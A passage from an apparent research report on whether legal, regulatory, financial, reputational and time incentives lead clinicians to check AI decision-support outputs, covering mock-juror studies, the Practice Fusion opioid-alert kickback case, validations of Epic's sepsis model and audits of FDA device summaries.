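The effects have also shrunk. In the US samples, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, which could reflect changing attitudes to AI or differences in recruitment and wording. Tacconelli and colleagues think participants in all three of their samples weigh both the standard of care and the algorithm's advice. The evidence is weakest for the physicians, because a simple preference for following the AI would fit their ratings about as well.

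Both studies excluded many people for failing attention or comprehension checks. Tobia and colleagues analysed 1,356 of the 2,060 who finished, and their results did not change when they included everyone. The remaining groups ranged from 284 to 401 people, so some versions were evidently harder to follow than others. A more important limitation for the question of checking is that every version described what the doctor decided but not how carefully, so a juror could not judge a doctor more favourably for having investigated the advice. There was also no version without AI.

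### Mock jurors and missed findings

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). One version of the experiment involved no AI. In the others, the researchers varied at random whether an AI system had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates. The results for the brain bleed follow.

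| What participants were told | Share siding with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and its false omission rate was given | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Telling participants the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its negative results that are wrong, reduced the share who blamed the radiologist by about 17 percentage points. Bernstein says that error rates also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict AI. His explanation is that people tend to assume AI is always right until told otherwise. Another possible explanation is that a low false omission rate suggested to participants that the bleed was unusually hard to see, since the software rarely misses one.

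Compared with no AI, overruling a correct alarm raised the share siding with the patient by nearly 20 percentage points, while agreeing with a wrong negative result lowered it by only about six. A radiologist worried about lawsuits therefore has a strong reason to accept alarms, but still needs to look carefully at scans the software did not flag.

Accepting every alarm is a poor policy when many are false, as they are for bleeding on head CT in ordinary emergency patients. A radiologist who overrules such alarms will usually be right, but a jury hears only about the case that went wrong. Neither lawsuit in Bernstein's experiment involved a patient harmed by treatment for a nonexistent bleed, so the experiment can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who accepted a false alarm.

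Performance information could therefore be useful to a doctor in court even if it never affected a diagnosis. That gives clinicians a reason to want it, but not necessarily to check individual outputs. In Bernstein's experiment, the error rates helped both the radiologist who had agreed with the software and the one who had overruled it.

In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's group tested whether jurors blame a radiologist less for taking more care. All 282 participants read that a radiologist had overruled a correct AI alarm and that the patient had suffered brain damage after receiving a blood thinner. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

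Jurors probably gave credit for a second look or for an opinion formed independently. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that they may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine, but this doesn't quite fit, because the radiologist in the single reading had rejected the machine's advice. Under either explanation, the result is the clearest evidence that liability could encourage checking, though it covers only one kind of error. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether two readings would protect a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality, and AuntMinnie points out that two readings may take longer.

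### Lawsuits so far

Mock jurors read a page or two, hear no expert witnesses and do not deliberate. Real cases would be better evidence, but there are few. Michelle Mello searched US court decisions for an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In Stanford University's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, she called the signals specific to AI "pretty faint", but she found enough cases about other software to suggest how courts may reason. In England, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to an opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The opinion article's writer advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system produced it.

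Doctors can respond to the fear of a lawsuit even if lawsuits are rare. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, 32.3% were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. 30.8% said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, while only 6.2% said they looked less carefully after a negative result. These answers are self-reported, and few radiologists would readily admit to looking less carefully. But the pattern resembles that in Bernstein's experiment, with more pressure from alarms than from negative results. *Radiologist burnout* adds that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer could later find them.

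### A duty to look for discriminatory inputs

US hospitals also have a regulatory reason to examine their algorithms. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it to clinical algorithms in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). The relevant provision, 45 CFR 92.210, imposes three duties on these organisations:

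- They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of patient care decision support tools.
- They must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring any of those characteristics.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the provision covers paper tools, such as triage flowcharts, as well as software.

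The provision encourages only a narrow kind of checking. A hospital can search for race among an algorithm's inputs without learning whether its predictions are accurate for Black patients. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described in *Science* a widely used algorithm that did not use race. It predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. A search for race among the inputs would have missed this, although the general ban on discrimination might still apply. The duty also falls mainly on the organisation, so an employed doctor has little personal reason to do the search.

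The provision appears to remain in force in late 2026. CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces its text as of February. In June, HHS (2026) announced that a federal court had struck down parts of the 2024 rule but said that its core protections continued. IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) identifies those parts as the ones that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, which do not concern decision support tools.

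Another change could matter more for algorithms. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule under which HHS will no longer use disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. The disparate impact test asks whether an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than another, and was meant to catch practices such as using an algorithm that never mentions race but works worse for one group. The Title VI rule does not by itself repeal the duty to look for discriminatory inputs, but hospitals may have less reason to fear enforcement over unequal results.

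*ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, a National Law Review article on an October 2026 rule for health-record software, advises developers of predictive tools to assess their continuing obligations under nondiscrimination law.

### The alert that an opioid maker paid for

Liability and regulation mostly affect people who use an algorithm in good faith. Payment can distort the advice the algorithm gives. The best-documented case is Practice Fusion, a company whose health-record software was used mainly by small medical practices. For years doctors got the software free because the company sold advertising.

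In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from a major opioid maker. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert in its health-record software, intended to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids. From 2016 until the spring of 2019, the alert prompted doctors to assess a patient's pain and then offered treatment options that included opioids.

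The Justice Department said Practice Fusion let the drug companies that sponsored its alerts help choose the guidelines behind them, set the criteria for when they appeared and, in some cases, draft the wording. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Prosecutors did not name the opioid maker at the time, but Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty later in 2020 to charges that covered its payments to Practice Fusion.

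About $26 million of the $145 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture under a deferred prosecution agreement, which let the company avoid a conviction if it met certain conditions. The other $118.6 million or so settled civil claims that Practice Fusion had taken kickbacks from the opioid maker and other drug companies and, separately, had misrepresented what its software could do. The total therefore does not measure the harm from the pain alert alone.

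Prosecutors said that doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. The comparison was not randomised, and doctors who saw more patients in pain may have received more alerts. The difference suggests that the alert worked as intended but can't show how many prescriptions it caused.

Those doctors had some grounds to doubt the advice. In March 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised doctors to prefer other treatments for chronic pain, and to start with immediate-release opioids if they prescribed opioids at all. But the alert looked like ordinary clinical guidance. Knowing its sensitivity and specificity would not have helped the doctors recognise bad advice, because it may have identified patients in pain perfectly well. They needed to know who had paid for the alert, and some disclosure rules have covered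 funding.

The case also shows a weakness in relying on the standard of care. A busy doctor may treat an alert in the health record as a summary of standard practice, but here the company selling the drug had helped decide the alert's content.

### Paying for use

Vendors can also pay hospitals. Casey Ross reported in STAT in 2021 that Epic, the largest supplier of health-record software to US hospitals, had offered some of them up to $1 million to adopt features that included its predictive algorithms. This is a news report rather than a court record, and the payments covered more than algorithms. Unlike in Practice Fusion's arrangement, the money did not come from a company trying to sell a drug. But a hospital that is paid to switch on an algorithm has an incentive not to look hard for reasons to leave it off, and its clinicians may never learn of the payment.

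Public insurers can create a similar incentive. In October 2020, Medicare began paying hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for using a program that looks for blocked arteries on the scans of people with suspected strokes. Such payments can help useful software spread, but a hospital earns nothing more if its radiologists have measured how often the program is wrong on their own patients.

Some language-model services for clinicians make money from advertising, as Practice Fusion originally did. OpenEvidence, the medical product that the Israeli physicians tried, is free to verified US clinicians and sells advertising. In the Practice Fusion kickback case, a drug maker paid to help write the advice itself, which is different from paying for an advertisement beside it. But a company funded by advertising still earns more when doctors use its service more often, whether or not they open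 the cited papers. Because doctors pay nothing, there is also no purchase decision to prompt a review of the service.

### The opinion of colleagues

Doctors also care what other doctors think of them, partly because specialists depend on referrals. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, by Yang, Dai and colleagues, reports an experiment that 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins completed after being emailed in August 2024. Each read one account of a physician who recommended a new drug to a patient with diabetes. The physician either did not use generative AI, used it as the main decision aid, or used it only to verify a decision.

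| Average rating | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical skill (1–7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1–7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience (1–5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

All the differences were statistically significant. The recommendation was the same in every version, so participants were reacting to how the physician had reached it. They still rated generative AI slightly above the midpoint for ensuring accurate assessments, and a tool customised for their own institution higher.

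Dai said in Medical Economics' *Physicians who use AI face a 'competence penalty,' Johns Hopkins study finds* (2025) that the stigma may be an obstacle to better care. He may be right, but some of the lower ratings may be sensible. A colleague who lets an untested language model take the lead on a drug choice perhaps deserves less confidence, even if the choice turns out well. The lower rating for the physician who used the model to check a decision is harder to defend, since that physician decided first and then sought a second opinion.

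The experiment did not directly test whether this discourages open checking. "Verify" meant using AI to check the doctor, whereas the safeguard discussed here is the doctor checking the AI. But both require the doctor to admit having consulted it. A doctor who expects to lose respect may avoid AI altogether, or may consult it privately on a phone and leave it out of the notes, so that colleagues can't question its advice and the hospital can't count its errors. But the physician who only verified was rated 1.2 points higher for skill than the one who used AI as the main aid, so reputation also gives doctors a reason to show that they formed their own view first.

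The evidence for any of this behaviour is indirect. The experiment measured ratings by volunteers from one health system, and fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 clinicians on the mailing list took part. It used one routine case and predates much of the recent growth in doctors' use of AI, which may have reduced the stigma.

### Employment and minutes

Doctors who own a practice can refuse to install an algorithm, but employed doctors usually work with whatever their employer has bought. Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi argue in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* that physicians unconvinced by AI once had little reason to adopt it, whereas most now work for hospitals or companies and have had to accept electronic systems that others chose. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of physicians in private practice fell from 60.1% in 2012 to 42.2% in 2024.

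Federal payment rules reinforce the trend. According to the National Law Review, clinicians and hospitals can avoid payment cuts by taking part in Medicare's programme for electronic records, which requires them to use certified software. This makes it expensive to abandon the health record in which many algorithms run, although it does not oblige anyone to follow an algorithm's advice.

Doctors who can't remove an algorithm have less incentive to evaluate it as a whole, because proving that it is poor gains them little beyond knowing when to ignore it. But employment could also help evaluation, because an employer can pay someone to do a review that no individual doctor has reason to do. Takahashi and colleagues give an opinion on how much influence employed doctors have but don't measure it, and some hospitals do put clinicians on their AI committees.

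Doctors have little time to assess each AI output, whether or not they are employees. Using time stamps from about 21 million US primary care visits, Hannah Neprash and colleagues reported in 2021 that the average visit lasted 18 minutes. In Qazi's trial, wrong advice misled many of the physicians even though they had most of that time for each written case and no patient to examine.

The 2% clinic described earlier has 116 alarms per 1,000 patients. If checking an alarm takes five minutes, the clinic spends nearly 10 hours to find 18 people with the condition, or about 32 minutes for each. That may be well worth it for cancer, but the time comes out of the doctor's day, and 98 of the 116 checks find nothing.

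Lack of time favours whichever is less work, accepting the AI's output or dismissing it, which depends on how the hospital has set up the software. If a doctor can dismiss a sepsis alert with one click but has to order blood tests to act on it, time pressure favours dismissal. In the case of the harmless thyroid cyst, accepting the AI's flag was less work for the endocrinologist than overriding it.

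### When the incentives conflict

The table sorts these incentives by the behaviour they encourage.

| Incentive | Behaviour it encourages | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal protection for standard care | Accepting standard advice and rejecting unusual advice, both unchecked | Legal analysis; mock jurors support only the first part |
| Blame for overruling a correct alarm | Accepting alarms unchecked | Mock jurors and a small survey |
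| Credit for reading the scan first without AI | Checking | One mock-juror experiment |
| Nondiscrimination rule | Checking of inputs, by the institution | Text of the rule |
| Payments for adoption or use | Accepting tools and their advice unchecked | One prosecution, news reports and payment rules |
| Colleagues' opinions | Avoiding or hiding AI, or forming one's own view first | One experiment on ratings |
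| Lack of time | Whichever response takes less work | Visit lengths; no direct test |

Most of these incentives encourage something other than checking, and the few that encourage it often conflict with the need to save time. Reading a scan twice may protect a radiologist in court, but it lengthens every case to guard against a lawsuit that will probably never come. If the employer counts only the number of scans read, reading twice also counts against the radiologist. Employers can change this choice without teaching anyone more statistics if they schedule time for the first reading and record it.

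## Observation of deployed algorithms and of hospitals that use them

An afternoon's experiment can't show whether clinicians would notice a poor algorithm over years of ordinary use. The longest public record of such use concerns the Epic sepsis model, an alert that comes with Epic's health-record software and that hundreds of US hospitals have switched on.

Epic built the first version of its sepsis prediction model from the records of three health systems. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a penalised logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds the weights up. These facts include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. The software calculates a score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout the hospital stay.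 In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis prediction model with little outside scrutiny. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, from The Pew Charitable Trusts, 170 hospitals and care providers had started using it since 2017. The FDA did not have to review it first, and no central body collected reports of its failures. Instead, purchasers had Epic's fact sheet, which gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review.

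### The Michigan validation

In June 2021 a University of Michigan team published a much lower AUC, 0.63. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The counts below are for an alert set at a score of 6, and some were calculated by subtraction.

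| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model therefore had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, and it flagged 18% of all hospitalisations.

Those figures still overstate the alert's usefulness, because most of the 843 patients it correctly flagged were already getting prompt treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in good time. To find one patient its doctors had overlooked, a hospital would have had to look into 38 flagged patients. Over the study period, that is about 22 newly flagged patients a day and four useful alerts a week.

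### Why the developer's figure was higher

Epic's figure and Michigan's could both be correct. Singh, who co-authored the validation, said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, a definition he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients or hospitals. A billing code also doesn't record the hour at which sepsis began, so it is hard to tell an early warning from a late one in a test that relies on codes.

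The model's measured performance depends substantially on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a later version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under Medicare's quality-reporting definition, 0.89 under the international consensus definition (Sepsis-3) and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition.

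Timing matters even more. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist at Michigan, and her colleagues examined the original model's scores for 77,000 adults. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results:

| Scores included | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

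In a stricter analysis, which excluded every score after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

This is probably because the model's inputs include things doctors do when they suspect sepsis. A worried doctor orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so starting them raised the score, and the alert came when the patient was already being treated.

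*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the antibiotic order was already in the record when the software calculated the score. Checks for data leakage therefore won't find the problem, because they look for models accidentally tested on information that did not exist at the time of the prediction. The paper also cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results or vital signs, performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

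Doctors might also think well of an algorithm that repeats their own suspicions, because many of its alerts would be for patients they already believed to be septic and would therefore seem right. Nobody has measured how much this raised clinicians' opinion of the Epic model.

Differences between hospitals explain some of the remaining gap. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (University of Michigan) describes research in which the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of only 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes at two county emergency departments.

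### Epic's reply and the second version

In its published replies, Epic puts much of the responsibility on its customers. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a spokesperson, asked about false alarms, said hospitals could tailor the model to their own practice. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in the same publication, reports that when other researchers found that the alert came long after clinicians had acted, Epic replied that each organisation chooses its own threshold.

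The choice of threshold can't explain an AUC of 0.63, because the AUC covers every threshold, though a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also notes that Michigan's setting of 6 was within the range Epic recommended. Local tailoring is a better defence, provided that hospitals have the staff to do it.

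Epic said it had begun work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared. The second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and lets a hospital retrain the model on its own records. Hospitals have switched slowly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first.

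Three evaluations of the second version appeared in the first half of 2026. One is *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston.

| Evaluation | Version | AUC per patient | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bennett and colleagues, Colorado | 1 | 0.73 | 66% | 44% |
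| Wong, Otles and colleagues, Michigan | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed) | 7–14% |
| The same four systems | 2, locally tuned | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Massachusetts (Sepsis-3) | 2, locally trained | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts | 2, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Most rows differ in their thresholds, patients or definition of sepsis, so the fairest comparison is between the two rows from the four health systems, where both versions scored the same patients. The second version did better at every site. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before the clinicians' first antibiotic, lactate or culture order were counted.

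Other results are less favourable. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, although in their discussion they describe performance before clinical recognition as essentially unchanged. The second version is also unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met these conditions, and the evaluation left them out.

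Even the better model gives mostly false alarms. The number depends on whether researchers count patients or alerts. Using the usual method, which counts patients, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alarms for every true one. For patients who develop sepsis, that method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, and for everyone else it takes the highest score of the entire stay. If a patient sets off false alarms on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, Monday's alarms are not counted. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction separately, there were 24 false alarms for every true one, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

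The 0.62 may understate how well the model performs at hospitals that retrain it, since the other two teams found 0.75 to 0.86 when they evaluated single predictions over the following 4 to 12 hours. The studies agree more closely on the burden of false alarms. In the four health systems, sepsis followed within those periods after only 2% to 5% of the scores above the threshold, and the figure at Tufts was 4%.

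Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a time, such as eight hours, after the first, but Tuttle and colleagues disagree. When they simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced later alerts that would have mattered. A hospital that silences alerts to reduce the burden on its nurses may therefore lose the useful ones.

None of these evaluations measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues mention one before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the original alert went live. That study identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff were looking harder for sepsis, they probably recorded milder cases too, which would lower the death rate even if the alert saved nobody.

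### Who noticed

The Michigan paper appeared about four years after the first hospitals adopted the model. The warnings published in between came from people who analysed stored scores. Bennett and colleagues, whose co-authors included an Epic employee, studied 8,206 hospitalisations at five Colorado hospitals in 2017. They concluded that the model was moderately accurate and better than the hospitals' existing warning score. They also reported that it reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, so staff may already have noticed some of these patients. They had therefore described the model's central weakness two years before it became widely known.

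Doctors and nurses may well have complained about the alert long before that, since informal complaints are rarely published. But they were poorly placed to diagnose the problem. A missed case produces no alert, so the doctor who treats it has no reason to think about the software. A late alert looks like agreement with the diagnosis the doctor has already made. False alarms are visible, but so few patients have sepsis that even a sound algorithm would produce many.

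Clinicians did catch one failure. Nurses' reports of too many alerts led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch off its sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it.

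| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in hospital per day | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The nurses were right that the number of alerts had risen, but the study did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the additional alerts may have been correct. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* treats the episode as an example of clinicians and a governance committee catching dataset shift. They at least caught a sudden increase in work, which anyone on the ward can see without knowing how the patients fared. The algorithm's sensitivity was already 33% in data from 2018–2019, before the pandemic, but that involved no change from one week to the next that staff could have noticed.

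Michigan was also unusually well equipped to respond, because it had a committee for clinical algorithms, headed by Singh, who was studying this model. Nurses at other hospitals who made the same complaint may have had nobody to send it to.

### How many hospitals test their algorithms

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's survey. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2023 round and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. About a quarter of all US hospitals were therefore using predictive models without having checked their accuracy locally.

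Hospitals were more likely to have tested their models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed models of their own. Clinicians would most need to act as the safeguard in hospitals that did not test, because no one else there is checking the models.

The 2024 results were more encouraging. Roughly four in five hospitals that used such models reported evaluating them for accuracy, and three in four reported evaluating them for bias. Both rounds rely on hospitals' own reports. A hospital can answer yes after a six-month study or after an afternoon with the vendor's dashboard, and the survey doesn't record what the evaluations found or whether a hospital ever rejected a model because of the results.

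### What a local validation involves

Dutta and colleagues' study doubles as a description of thorough local validation. Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the Boston area, wanted to know how the second version performed before considering it for clinical use. The work had several stages:

1. Staff matched the model's inputs to the fields in their own records and trained it on about 250,000 earlier visits.
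2. From March to August 2024, the software scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but the scores stayed hidden from clinicians.
3. The team extracted from the records which patients had developed sepsis, and when, and read 35 records in full to check the extraction.
4. They compared scores with outcomes at many thresholds, for each type of ward and patient group, and separately for the period before treatment.
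5. They recalculated performance week by week to look for a decline, and found none.

Keeping the scores hidden matters because a live alert can affect its own evaluation. It may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis, which makes the alert look accurate. The four health systems in the other large study could not run a silent test because their staff already depended on the first version's alerts. The share of patients with sepsis stayed the same after the systems switched versions, which suggests the distortion was small.

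The detailed results would be much more useful to a committee than the overall AUC of 0.89. Two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home the same day, most of whom were easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, for whom the distinction is harder, the AUC was 0.75. With a threshold of 9, the model would catch 82% of sepsis cases and flag 21% of all visits, and staff would have to assess nearly nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The committee has to decide how many unnecessary assessments it would accept for one earlier diagnosis.

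A hospital can't rely on a threshold chosen at another hospital. In the four-system study, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed well over 40% of its cases.

There are few published cost figures. At Stanford, Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that auditing models used in advance care planning for reliability and for fairness to different groups took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. A large academic centre can do that much work for an important algorithm, but perhaps not for each of several dozen. Monitoring then adds work for as long as the algorithm is in use, and a small hospital may wait a long time for enough cases to detect a decline in performance. DiMe observes that the health systems with consistent results have dedicated implementation teams and leaders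 who will absorb the cost of failed pilots, and that most health systems have neither.

### Overrides and incident reports

Once an algorithm is in use, clinicians provide evidence about it through how they respond to its output and what they report. Many health record systems log whether a doctor accepted or dismissed an alert, so a committee can collect this data continuously with little extra effort.

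Data on how clinicians respond to alerts are hard to interpret. Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, another sepsis alert, during two years of use at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts, which is unusually high, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. These rates don't show how many of the other 62% were false alarms that clinicians correctly dismissed and how many were septic patients they missed. Septic patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than the others. But clinicians probably confirmed the more obvious cases faster, and would have treated those cases faster even without the alert.

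To find out who was right, someone has to review the cases. Nanji and colleagues did this for medication alerts, which follow fixed rules and don't learn from data, in a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing. Two of the alert types make the point:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

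Doctors were nearly always right to ignore the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to ignore the kidney alerts, but a committee that looked only at override rates would have treated the two alike. A high acceptance rate is no more informative, since doctors would readily accept a sepsis alert that arrives after they have ordered antibiotics.

Incident reports are useful because a person has already judged that something went wrong, but they depend on that person connecting the event with the software. The Michigan nurses could do so easily because the alerts themselves were the nuisance. When a patient's sepsis goes unrecognised overnight, a colleague may report a delayed diagnosis without mentioning that the software gave no alert. This fits the interviews by Owens and colleagues, in which people had usually discovered failures by chance.

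Formal validation can also miscount a model's errors. When researchers apply the Sepsis-3 criteria to electronic records, they count a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this misses anyone whose sepsis was never treated. The evaluation therefore counts a low score for such a patient as a correct negative, although the model missed the sepsis too, and a high score as a false alarm, although it was the only warning anyone had.

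## The record of disclosure rules: what developers publish and who reads it

A hospital that can't run a silent test has to rely on what the developer discloses. In the United States, the main public document for an algorithm regulated as a medical device is a summary that the FDA releases after it authorises the product. Most of these products go through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A 510(k) summary typically describes the device, its performance testing and the basis for equivalence (Lui and Wang, 2026, *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*). Novel devices of low or moderate risk get a different summary, and devices that need full premarket approval get a longer account of the evidence on safety and effectiveness.

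### Audits of FDA summaries

Researchers audit these documents by checking each one for particular items. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, did this for 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Some of the counts below were calculated by subtraction.

| Item | Summaries without it |
| --- | --- |
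| Study design | 323 (47%) |
| Size of the training sample | 368 (53%) |
| Demographic information | 660 (96%) |
| Sensitivity | 525 (76%) |
| Specificity | 539 (78%) |
| Patient outcomes | 688 (over 99%) |

Only six summaries reported a randomised trial, and 53 reported a prospective study, which follows patients forward from enrolment instead of using old records.

The audit's figures for missing sensitivity and specificity overstate the problem, because the FDA's list of AI devices includes software that only sharpens a scan or outlines an organ. Sensitivity is not the natural measure for software that doesn't flag patients. The share of summaries without a sensitivity figure is therefore probably lower among algorithms that look for a disease, though the audit's total isn't enough to tell how much lower. This doesn't justify leaving out demographic information, because even software that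 sharpens images needs testing on a defined group of patients.

*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices out of 17 for what they reported about the model, its data and its performance. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure. Scores rose by an average of only 0.88 points after the FDA published guidelines on machine learning in 2021. The scale measures how much the manufacturer reported, so a low score does not mean that a device performs badly.

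Results for particular groups of patients are scarcer still. Wu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2021) found that performance was reported by demographic subgroup for 17 of 130 devices (13%). *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) found that 3.6% of 692 summaries gave study participants' race or ethnicity, and 82% did not give their ages. A reader who doesn't know whether a study included anyone over 80 can't tell whether its results apply on a geriatric ward.

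A purchasing committee that knows an algorithm's sensitivity and specificity, and how common the condition is among its own patients, can estimate the positive predictive value before buying it. If the summary omits sensitivity and specificity, the committee has to get them from the vendor or do without.

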